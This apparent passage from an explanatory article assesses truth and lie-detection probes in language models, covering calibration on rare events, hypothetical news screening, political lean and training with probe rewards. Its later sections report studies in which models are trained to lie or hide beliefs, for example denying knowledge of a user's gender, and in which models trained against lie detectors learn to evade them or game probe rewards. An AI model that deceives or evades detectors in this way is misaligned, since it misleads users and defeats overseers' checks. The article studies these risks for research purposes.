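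Waiting for outcomes is slow, so most studies use questions that have already resolved. The outcome can then leak in through other routes. A news article in the prompt may have been updated after the event. The probe's training questions can also reveal the answers to test questions. If a training question asks who won an election in May and a test question asks who will be prime minister in June, the probe may have learned which answer is right even though the language model never saw the result. Sarfati and colleagues found no identical questions across their training and test sets, but their check couldn't detect the same event described in different words. Splitting the questions by date, so that every training question resolves before the first test question opens, would prevent this kind of leak.

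### Rare events

Low error scores can be misleading for rare events. Suppose 2% of the countries in a dataset have a coup in a given year. A probe that returns 0.02 for every country has a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.02. Both look excellent, but the probe gives a stable country the same forecast as one on the verge of a coup, so its AUROC is 0.5. Sarfati and colleagues make the same point about probes that are near chance, and prefer the Brier score as a summary of calibration. For rare events, even the Brier score needs to be compared with the score of a constant forecast, which is about 0.02 here instead of the usual 0.25.

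Binning can also hide large errors. With ten equal-width bins, scores of 0.01 and 0.09 fall into the same bin. If a probe gives 0.01 to events that happen 9% of the time and 0.09 to an equal number that happen 1% of the time, both the average score and the average frequency are 0.05. The calibration error is therefore zero, even though the probe gives the higher score to the less likely events.

A correctness probe has a further problem with rare events. A model that always answers "no" to "Will there be a coup this year?" is right 98% of the time, so nearly every answer should get a correctness score close to 1. The useful information is in small differences between scores, such as between 0.99 (a 1% risk of a coup) and 0.90 (a 10% risk).

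Checking such small probabilities takes many questions. If 100 events each have a 1% chance of happening, there is a 37% chance that none of them does. If each has a 2% chance, there is still a 13% chance that none does. Seeing none of the 100 events happen therefore barely distinguishes a 1% chance from a 2% chance. For events such as nuclear war, there may never be enough outcomes to check the scores.

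## What would go wrong if such probes were used on real text?

A news article may report last month's unemployment rate, blame it on the minimum wage, call the government's response cruel and predict a recession. A truth probe would give each claim a number between 0 and 1, and readers couldn't tell from the numbers that only the first claim has an agreed answer.

### Three possible uses

Researchers have built prototypes that mark claims in a model's own answers. In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, Han, Band and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a long answer, a second model split it into single claims, and a probe score each claim. The display then coloured the matching words from red to green. In a biography of the linguist Alexander Vovin, the probe gave a score of 0.48 to the false claim that he was a fellow of the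 American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

Using a truth probe to screen public text, such as news articles and posts, is still only a proposal, but language models already check such text in other ways. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) describes how users of the social network X ask the chatbots Grok and Perplexity to check posts and get a written reply.

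Researchers have also used probes to reward models in training, though only in experiments on open models. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the company Goodfire, used them to reduce invented facts. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, used them to reduce lying.

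### A thousand claims from the news

Suppose a news site runs a truth probe on 1,000 claims from political articles and labels every claim that scores below 0.5 "false". The numbers here are invented. Of the 1,000 claims, 400 are plain factual claims, 300 of them true and 100 false, and the probe is 95% accurate on both groups. It therefore labels 95 of the false claims and 15 of the true ones "false".

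| Kind of claim | Claims | Labelled "false" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain facts | 400 | 110 |
| Disputed empirical claims | 250 | 120 |
| Moral claims | 150 | 70 |
| Vague claims | 100 | 45 |
| Forecasts | 100 | 55 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 |

Of the 400 "false" labels, 290 (about 73%) are on claims with no agreed answer. Only 95 (about 24%) are on claims that anyone has shown to be false.

The site could still truthfully advertise an accuracy of 95%, because it can measure accuracy only on the 400 plain facts. That figure would be the same whether the probe labelled none or all of the other 600 claims "false". Even with perfect accuracy on plain facts, the probe would give 390 "false" labels, and 290 of them would still be on claims with no agreed answer.

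### What probes can do with long answers

Probes are also less accurate on real text than on single sentences about cities. Han and colleagues trained theirs on answers about many topics and tested them on biographies. The AUROC was 0.73 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.76 for one with 405 billion parameters. When the same probes scored text by another model, GPT-4o mini, the AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.71. Screening news is more like this second test, since the probed model didn't write the articles.

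Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, had a narrower target. Their probes flag invented names, dates and citations while the model is writing. The best ones, which also slightly adjust the language model, detected about 70% of the invented details in long answers and wrongly flagged 10% of the genuine ones. If an answer contained 100 details, 20 of them invented, such a probe would catch 14, miss 6 and flag 8 genuine ones. Obeso and colleagues say this isn't reliable enough for production.

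The position of a falsehood also matters. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that probes trained on single statements worked well on short conversations that ended with a falsehood, but very poorly when the conversation continued after it. It helped a lot to add a fixed request at the end to consider whether the conversation contained a lie. They tested only two models, each with 8 billion parameters. They also centred the activations separately for each topic and format, which a news site couldn't do for a single new article.

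### Forced verdicts

The training labels put some claims in the wrong class. Obeso and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 search the web and label each detail "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". They counted the last two as invented. This is reasonable for a made-up court case, which would leave no trace on the web, but a probe trained this way could also learn to flag true details about obscure people.

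The labels also contain ordinary mistakes. A person who checked 50 details agreed with Claude on 84% of them. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in passages from Wikipedia, the labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

Han and colleagues used two labels, supported or not supported, and found that filtering out subjective claims generally improved the probes' results. The filter makes sense for measuring factual accuracy. But if a news site reports test results with the filter on and then runs the probe without it, its readers will also see verdicts on the subjective claims that the test left out.

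Forcing a verdict on forecasts also throws away useful information. Suppose the 55 forecasts labelled "false" in the example have calibrated scores that average 0.3. About 16 or 17 of these events will happen, so the accurate label would be "unlikely", not "false".

### A political lean that looks like a measurement

Suppose half of the 250 disputed claims in the example favour the left and half favour the right, and the probe labels 35 of the left-leaning claims and 85 of the right-leaning ones "false". The site could then publish a chart that lists 28% of the left's disputed claims as false, compared with 68% of the right's. The chart would look like a measurement of honesty, although nobody has established which of these claims are false.

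A gap like this is plausible, because probes on a Llama model with no persona scored most liberal factual claims as true. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) also found that, without a persona, the larger instruction-tuned models it tested gave mostly left-libertarian answers to a political questionnaire. It describes this as a tendency among models that engage with the questions reliably, since weaker models' answers depended more on the format.

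Even an apparently neutral instruction can change how a model represents value-laden words. When Kozlowski and colleagues told the Llama model to respond as a helpful AI assistant, the correlation between how "liberal" and how "good" common words were in its activations rose from 0.02 to 0.21. They measured words rather than probe scores, but if a site tests its probe without a system prompt and then adds one, the probe may behave slightly differently than it did in testing.

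Checking one model's scores against a second model's may not help much. Kozlowski and colleagues compared how liberal and conservative personas changed the relations between concepts in eight models, and the changes correlated at an average of 0.84 between models. If a prompt or an article shifts one model's scores in a political direction, it may well shift another's the same way, so their agreement would be weak evidence that either is right.

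### Honest answers marked as lies

"Economists disagree about the minimum wage" can be an honest answer or a way to avoid stating a view. The words are the same in both cases, so a lie detector has to identify what the model believes. In a June 2026 study, Cooney and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested how well detectors do this.

The researchers first told 31 open models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, to lie about trivia that the models knew. They then trained 13 models to hide something. One kind of model treated every user as a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it chose the feminine form "je suis allée". When asked directly, it replied that it had no information about the user's gender, although its written reasoning showed otherwise. The same reply from an ordinary model would be honest.

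The table gives median results for three detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on plain facts, with prompts to be honest or deceptive | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
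| Probe read as the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

On lies that a model had been trained to tell, the probe trained on plain facts still ranked a lie above an honest answer about three times in four, but its classifications were barely better than guessing. Cooney and colleagues had set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary answers, and that threshold didn't suit the new material. A news site that used a threshold of 0.5 could have the same problem.

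Training isn't the only reason for the drop. When a prompt gave the model the secret about the user's gender, the probe trained on plain facts was again close to chance. The probe that used the follow-up question reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 in that test, so training probably explains that probe's decline.

A fourth detector, in which another language model read the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. This score is partly due to selection, because Cooney and colleagues kept only cases where the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. They think detectors could plausibly contribute to a wider audit, which they call the weak hope. The strong hope is to make confident claims about a model's beliefs, and current methods are far from achieving it. Labeling an individual answer a lie depends on being able to make such claims.

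The FAR.AI study shows how often detectors could flag honest answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained detectors on three datasets and tested each on the same conversations, in which an assistant either reveals or hides sensitive information. They set every detector to catch 90% of the lies. In the Llama model, a detector trained on similar conversations wrongly flagged 0.3% of the honest answers, while one trained on 612 simple facts from Marks and Tegmark flagged 14%. In the Qwen model, the detector trained on similar conversations flagged 1.9%, and detectors trained on a different set of lies flagged 43% to 67%.

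These honest answers weren't hedges about disputed claims, and how often detectors flag such hedges is still untested. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*, which describes the research group's entry in a July 2026 lie-detection contest, shows one possible cause of such flags. In one step of the method, a language model rewrote each answer as a list of factual statements with the hedging removed. "Some studies suggest that a higher minimum wage may reduce employment" could then become "A higher minimum wage reduces employment", and the detector would judge a claim that wasn't in the answer. Any system that splits text into short claims before scoring them could have the same problem.

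Researchers can't easily fix this with better labels, because people also struggle to say which answers are lies. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples and had GPT-5 review the candidate lies with full background information, which changed about a quarter of the labels. In many of the disputed cases, a model had agreed with a user, which could be flattery, a change of mind or random variation between answers.

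### Do readers defer to a verdict?

In a study by He and colleagues, 705 American adults rated political headlines for trustworthiness, checked them with a chatbot, and then rated them again. The two chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. One used left-leaning news sources and a left-leaning prompt, and the other used right-leaning ones. Each reply began with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable.

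Correct verdicts moved people's trust in the right direction, even when the chatbot's politics differed from their own. But trust also changed significantly when the chatbot was wrong or gave an inconclusive answer. In the news example, a "false" label could therefore lower readers' trust in a disputed claim without providing any evidence against it.

The participants talked with the chatbot and could see its sources, so the results may not apply to a score shown without an explanation. Such a score might persuade fewer people, but it would also make mistakes harder to notice, since a reader can check a cited article but can't inspect an activation.

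### Rewarding a model for its probe scores

A bad label on a news site misleads the people who see it, but when a probe's scores are used as a training reward, errors can change every later answer the model gives. Suppose a probe gives 0.8 to "A higher minimum wage doesn't reduce employment", 0.6 to "The evidence is mixed" and 0.3 to "A higher minimum wage reduces employment". Training that rewards high scores will push the model to give the first answer whenever it is asked. If the 0.8 comes from the balance of opinion in the training text, the model will learn to present the popular view as fact.

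Prasad and colleagues did not test for this, but it could enter through the verdicts used to train their probes. They trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to notice, retract or correct invented claims in its own answers. The probes that supplied the reward were trained on verdicts from a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which searched the web. This works well for a made-up date, but for a disputed claim the reward would depend on which sources the search returned and how Gemini weighed them.

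The full system reduced invented claims by 58%. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the model writing better answers in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting corrections as the model wrote, which seemed to make the rest of the answer more careful, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The trained model made about as many checkable claims per answer as the original (63.4 against 63.6), so the improvement didn't come from making fewer claims.

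A model trained using the probe could also learn to satisfy it without becoming more accurate. Prasad and colleagues guarded against this by reading the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, which training couldn't alter. They found no sign of evasion but say that further training might produce it.

FAR.AI's method is less direct. A lie detector flags suspicious answers, an expensive and reliable judge reviews those, and a cheap judge who often falls for lies reviews the rest. The judges' preferences then train a reward model, which in turn trains the language model. Hollinsworth and colleagues simulated the judges by giving each answer a value R, where the chance that answer a beats answer b is

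P(a beats b) = exp(R_a) / [exp(R_a) + exp(R_b)]

An honest answer has R = 1, an undetected lie has R = 2 and a detected lie has R = −1. An undetected lie therefore beats an honest answer 73% of the time, and a detected lie beats one 12% of the time. If the detector catches 60% of lies, honest answers win 64% of comparisons. But the model can still learn which lies go undetected and produce more of them.

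Cundy and Gleave (2025) introduced preference learning with lie detectors in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, and found that it can teach models either to be honest or to evade the detector. *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* (Cundy, 2025) reports that good detectors produced overwhelmingly honest models, while poor ones produced models that gave deceptive answers more than 80% of the time. With a detector set to catch 99% of lies, Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the share of undetected deceptive answers fell from 34% in a 1-billion-parameter model to 14% in a 405-billion-parameter model.

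They also tested a version without the expensive judge, in which every flagged answer gets R = −1, even if it is honest. An undetected lie then beats a wrongly flagged honest answer 95% of the time. Surprisingly, this version did about as well as the original, even in a test where the detector wrongly flagged up to half of the honest answers. This is probably because that detector caught 99% of the lies, so a flagged honest answer usually faced a flagged lie and won half the time. Unflagged honest answers won 88% of the time, so honest answers still won about 69% of comparisons overall.

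That protection depends on the detector flagging the competing answer. On the minimum wage, that answer might confidently state the popular view, which a probe could score as true. If the probe flagged "The evidence is mixed" but not the popular view, the hedged answer would lose 95% of the time.

### The case for using probes anyway

On the 400 plain facts in the news example, the probe finds 95 of the 100 false claims, and 86% of its "false" labels are correct. An editor with time to check only 110 claims would find far more false ones by starting with those the probe labels false than by choosing at random.

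A probe can also do better than the model's own judgement. Prasad and colleagues had Gemma write 256 possible corrections for each invented claim. Choosing the best one by probe score led to a successful correction or retraction nearly 15 percentage points more often than asking Gemma to grade its own attempts. Using the probes was also about 90 times cheaper than having Gemma check each correction. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, Obeso and colleagues' linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for the best method based on the model's uncertainty.

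Human fact-checkers are slow and make mistakes too. The one person who checked Obeso and colleagues' labels disagreed with Claude on 16% of the details, and in each of those cases at least one of the two must have been wrong. Fact-checkers also choose which claims to check, whereas a probe can score every claim in an article.

Probes compare less favourably with other automatic methods. In the July contest, EleutherAI tested five linear probes, and each ranked lies and honest answers backwards on at least one new dataset. Its best method without access to activations used a small language model to read the text and had an average AUROC of 0.926. Adding information from inside the model raised this only to 0.945. EleutherAI notes that most lies in the contest were about facts a reader could check, and that a weak judge may fail when the answer depends on weighing evidence. Disputed claims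 do depend on weighing evidence, but nobody has shown that probes handle them better.

### Declining to give a verdict

The simplest remedy is to give no verdict when the score is near 0.5. This removes some forced verdicts but not the confident ones. Half of the liberal factual claims in Kozlowski and colleagues' test scored 0.86 or more with their learned linear probe, so a site that withheld verdicts for scores between 0.2 and 0.8 would still have labelled at least half of them "true". Conformal prediction doesn't solve this either, because its guarantee holds only for claims like those used to set it up.

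Sorting claims by kind before scoring them would be better. Suppose a separate classifier distinguishes plain facts from all other claims with 90% accuracy, and its mistakes are unrelated to the probe's scores. Of the 600 other claims in the example, 60 are mistaken for plain facts and scored, and about 29 of these get a "false" label, compared with 290 without sorting. The share of "false" labels that fall on claims with no agreed answer drops from 73% to about 23%. However, the classifier also wrongly excludes 40 plain facts, which get no verdict.

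Declining to answer can also deprive users of correct answers. When Obeso and colleagues had a model stop and say "I don't know" whenever a probe score was too high, the answers it gave were more often right. But reducing errors meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

A site that declined to rate a claim would also have to say so. He and colleagues cite earlier research in which warning labels on some content led people to believe false content that had no label. A note such as "We don't rate moral claims" is therefore safer than no label, although even an inconclusive verdict may change how much readers trust a claim.

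### Labels that keep the disagreement

Researchers could also train probes on the spread of human judgements instead of forcing each claim into one class. If a share q of people call a claim true, the usual training loss for a probe score p becomes

loss = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = q. A claim that 60% of people accept would then have a target of 0.6.

The score is then a prediction of opinion, so it would be wrong to show it to readers as the probability that a claim is true. It also depends on who the labellers are, since trade unionists and restaurant owners would produce different targets for the minimum wage claim. The labels should also record each labeller's confidence, which an average alone would hide.

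### Scores for a named viewpoint

For moral and political claims, a site could replace one score with several, such as 0.9 under a conservative persona and 0.2 under a liberal one. Readers would see that the score depends on a viewpoint. They might also learn something about how the other side sees the claim.

Persona scores reflect the model's idea of a conservative or a liberal, which may differ from real voters. Before publishing such scores, a developer would need to compare them with surveys of the people they are meant to represent. A score for a named viewpoint also can't show whether an empirical claim is true. A conservative score of 0.1 for the claim that humans are causing climate change might correctly describe conservative opinion, but the claim would still be true.

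### Tests before release

A developer can find many of these problems by running the same claims under several personas before releasing a probe. The test should include the product's exact system prompt and settled claims that are awkward for each political side. Suppose the probe's scores for 90 of the 250 disputed claims in the example cross 0.5 when the persona changes from liberal to conservative. The site should withhold verdicts on those 90. The other 160 aren't necessarily safe to label, but the developer would know how often changing the persona alone changes the label.

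The test claims should also come from the kind of text the probe will process. On FAR.AI's page about their study, Hollinsworth and colleagues advise developers to match the detector's training data to the data they will use it on, and say this matters more than any other single choice.

Adding more variety to the training data may not be enough. Joint training helped truth probes across several kinds of truth, but Hopkins and colleagues had less success with lie detectors made by fine-tuning whole models. The detectors reached an AUROC of 0.95 on the kinds of lie in their training data but only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds. Combining more datasets didn't close the gap. A developer who wants to use a probe on moral claims or forecasts should therefore test it on those claims directly.

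### Rules on political neutrality

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set two conditions for language models that US federal agencies buy. The models must be truthful when users ask for factual information, and must "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". They must also be politically neutral, and developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to put these conditions into contracts.

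The order covers federal purchases, so it wouldn't stop a news site from publishing probe scores, but it would matter more to a company selling to the government. A tool that labels every claim true or false fits badly with the requirement to acknowledge uncertainty. Scores for a named viewpoint seem closer to what the order allows, because the user can see whose judgement they represent. A lean that a probe picks up from plain facts is harder to classify, since nobody built it in intentionally.

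The European Union's AI Act has no general requirement of political neutrality. It classifies systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, but that category probably wouldn't include a probe that a news site uses to check claims.
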